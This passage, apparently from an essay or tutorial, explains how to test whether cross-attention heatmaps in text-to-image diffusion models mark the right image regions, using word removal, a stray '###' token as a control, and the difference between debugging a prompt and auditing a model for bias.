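A heatmap for "hat" implies that removing "hat" from the prompt should change the picture mostly where the map is bright. Testing this prediction complements the "###" test, because removing "hat" should have an effect.

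In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) recorded a spatial map for each token in Stable Diffusion, removed one word at a time with the seed fixed, and generated the image again. They used a "spike score" to measure how far each head's distribution of token contributions moved after the removal. They report systematic patterns in where tokens act, shifts in meaning after removals, and heads that specialise in particular roles at different steps.

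The spike score measures a change inside the model, so it can't show on its own that the map marked the right part of the picture. Computing the score for "###" as well would be useful. If removing the symbol gave a spike as large as removing "hat", the model would clearly be responding to the symbol.

To check the region, a tester can compare the share of the image change inside the bright area with that area's share of the picture. Suppose the map for "hat" covers 10% of the picture and 60% of the change falls inside it. The change is then six times as concentrated there as it would be if spread evenly. If only 10% falls inside, the map did not help predict where the image would change. The tester can also use the "monkey" map's region as a comparison, in case removing any word changes the middle of the picture.

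Tang and colleagues avoided removing parts of the prompt because even a small change to it can rearrange the whole image. Comparing noise predictions on saved latents avoids this problem because the objects can't move.

Removing "hat" both with and without "###" in the prompt can settle some of the ambiguous outcomes. If the removal changes the same region to the same extent in both cases, the word's role hasn't changed, and its heatmap shouldn't have changed either. If the effects differ, a faithful heatmap should differ too, so one that stays the same is suspect.

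### Audits and prompt debugging

Someone debugging a prompt usually wants to know which word to change. They can use a heatmap to pick a candidate, then delete that word and generate a few images with different seeds. Because deleting the word tests its effect directly, an unstable heatmap does little harm beyond some wasted attempts.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish explanations by their purpose. An explanation meant to trace an output back to everything that influenced it, as in debugging, should include odd influences such as a stray symbol. If the purpose is to understand what the model relies on in general, the explanation should leave out influences that come and go with small changes. A heatmap that responds to "###" may therefore be useful for debugging but misleading to someone auditing the model's general behavior.

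A mistake also matters more in an audit, because the conclusion covers many prompts and other people may act on it. Suppose an auditor finds that the map for "nurse" is brightest on women's faces. The auditor should first check that the heatmap stays much the same after adding "###" and after several other harmless changes to the prompt. Even if it does, the finding only describes where attention falls. To claim that "nurse" makes the model draw women, the auditor has to replace the word with "person" or "doctor", generate many images with each word, and count how many show women.

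*BiasMap* (2025), which uses attention maps to look for social bias, can make a map for a concept that the prompt doesn't mention by combining the image's queries with keys from a separate text. An auditor using this method can add "###" to the separate text alone. The image is already finished, so any change in the map comes from the encoding of that text or from the softmax.

When a commercial system returns only images, an auditor can use only word-weight heatmaps and word removals. Stability is a particularly poor substitute for accuracy in this setting. Diffusers-Inpaint was as stable as the other editing models but ranked the keywords slightly worse than chance. An auditor should at least remove the highest-weighted and lowest-weighted words in separate runs and check that removing the highest-weighted word changes the image more.
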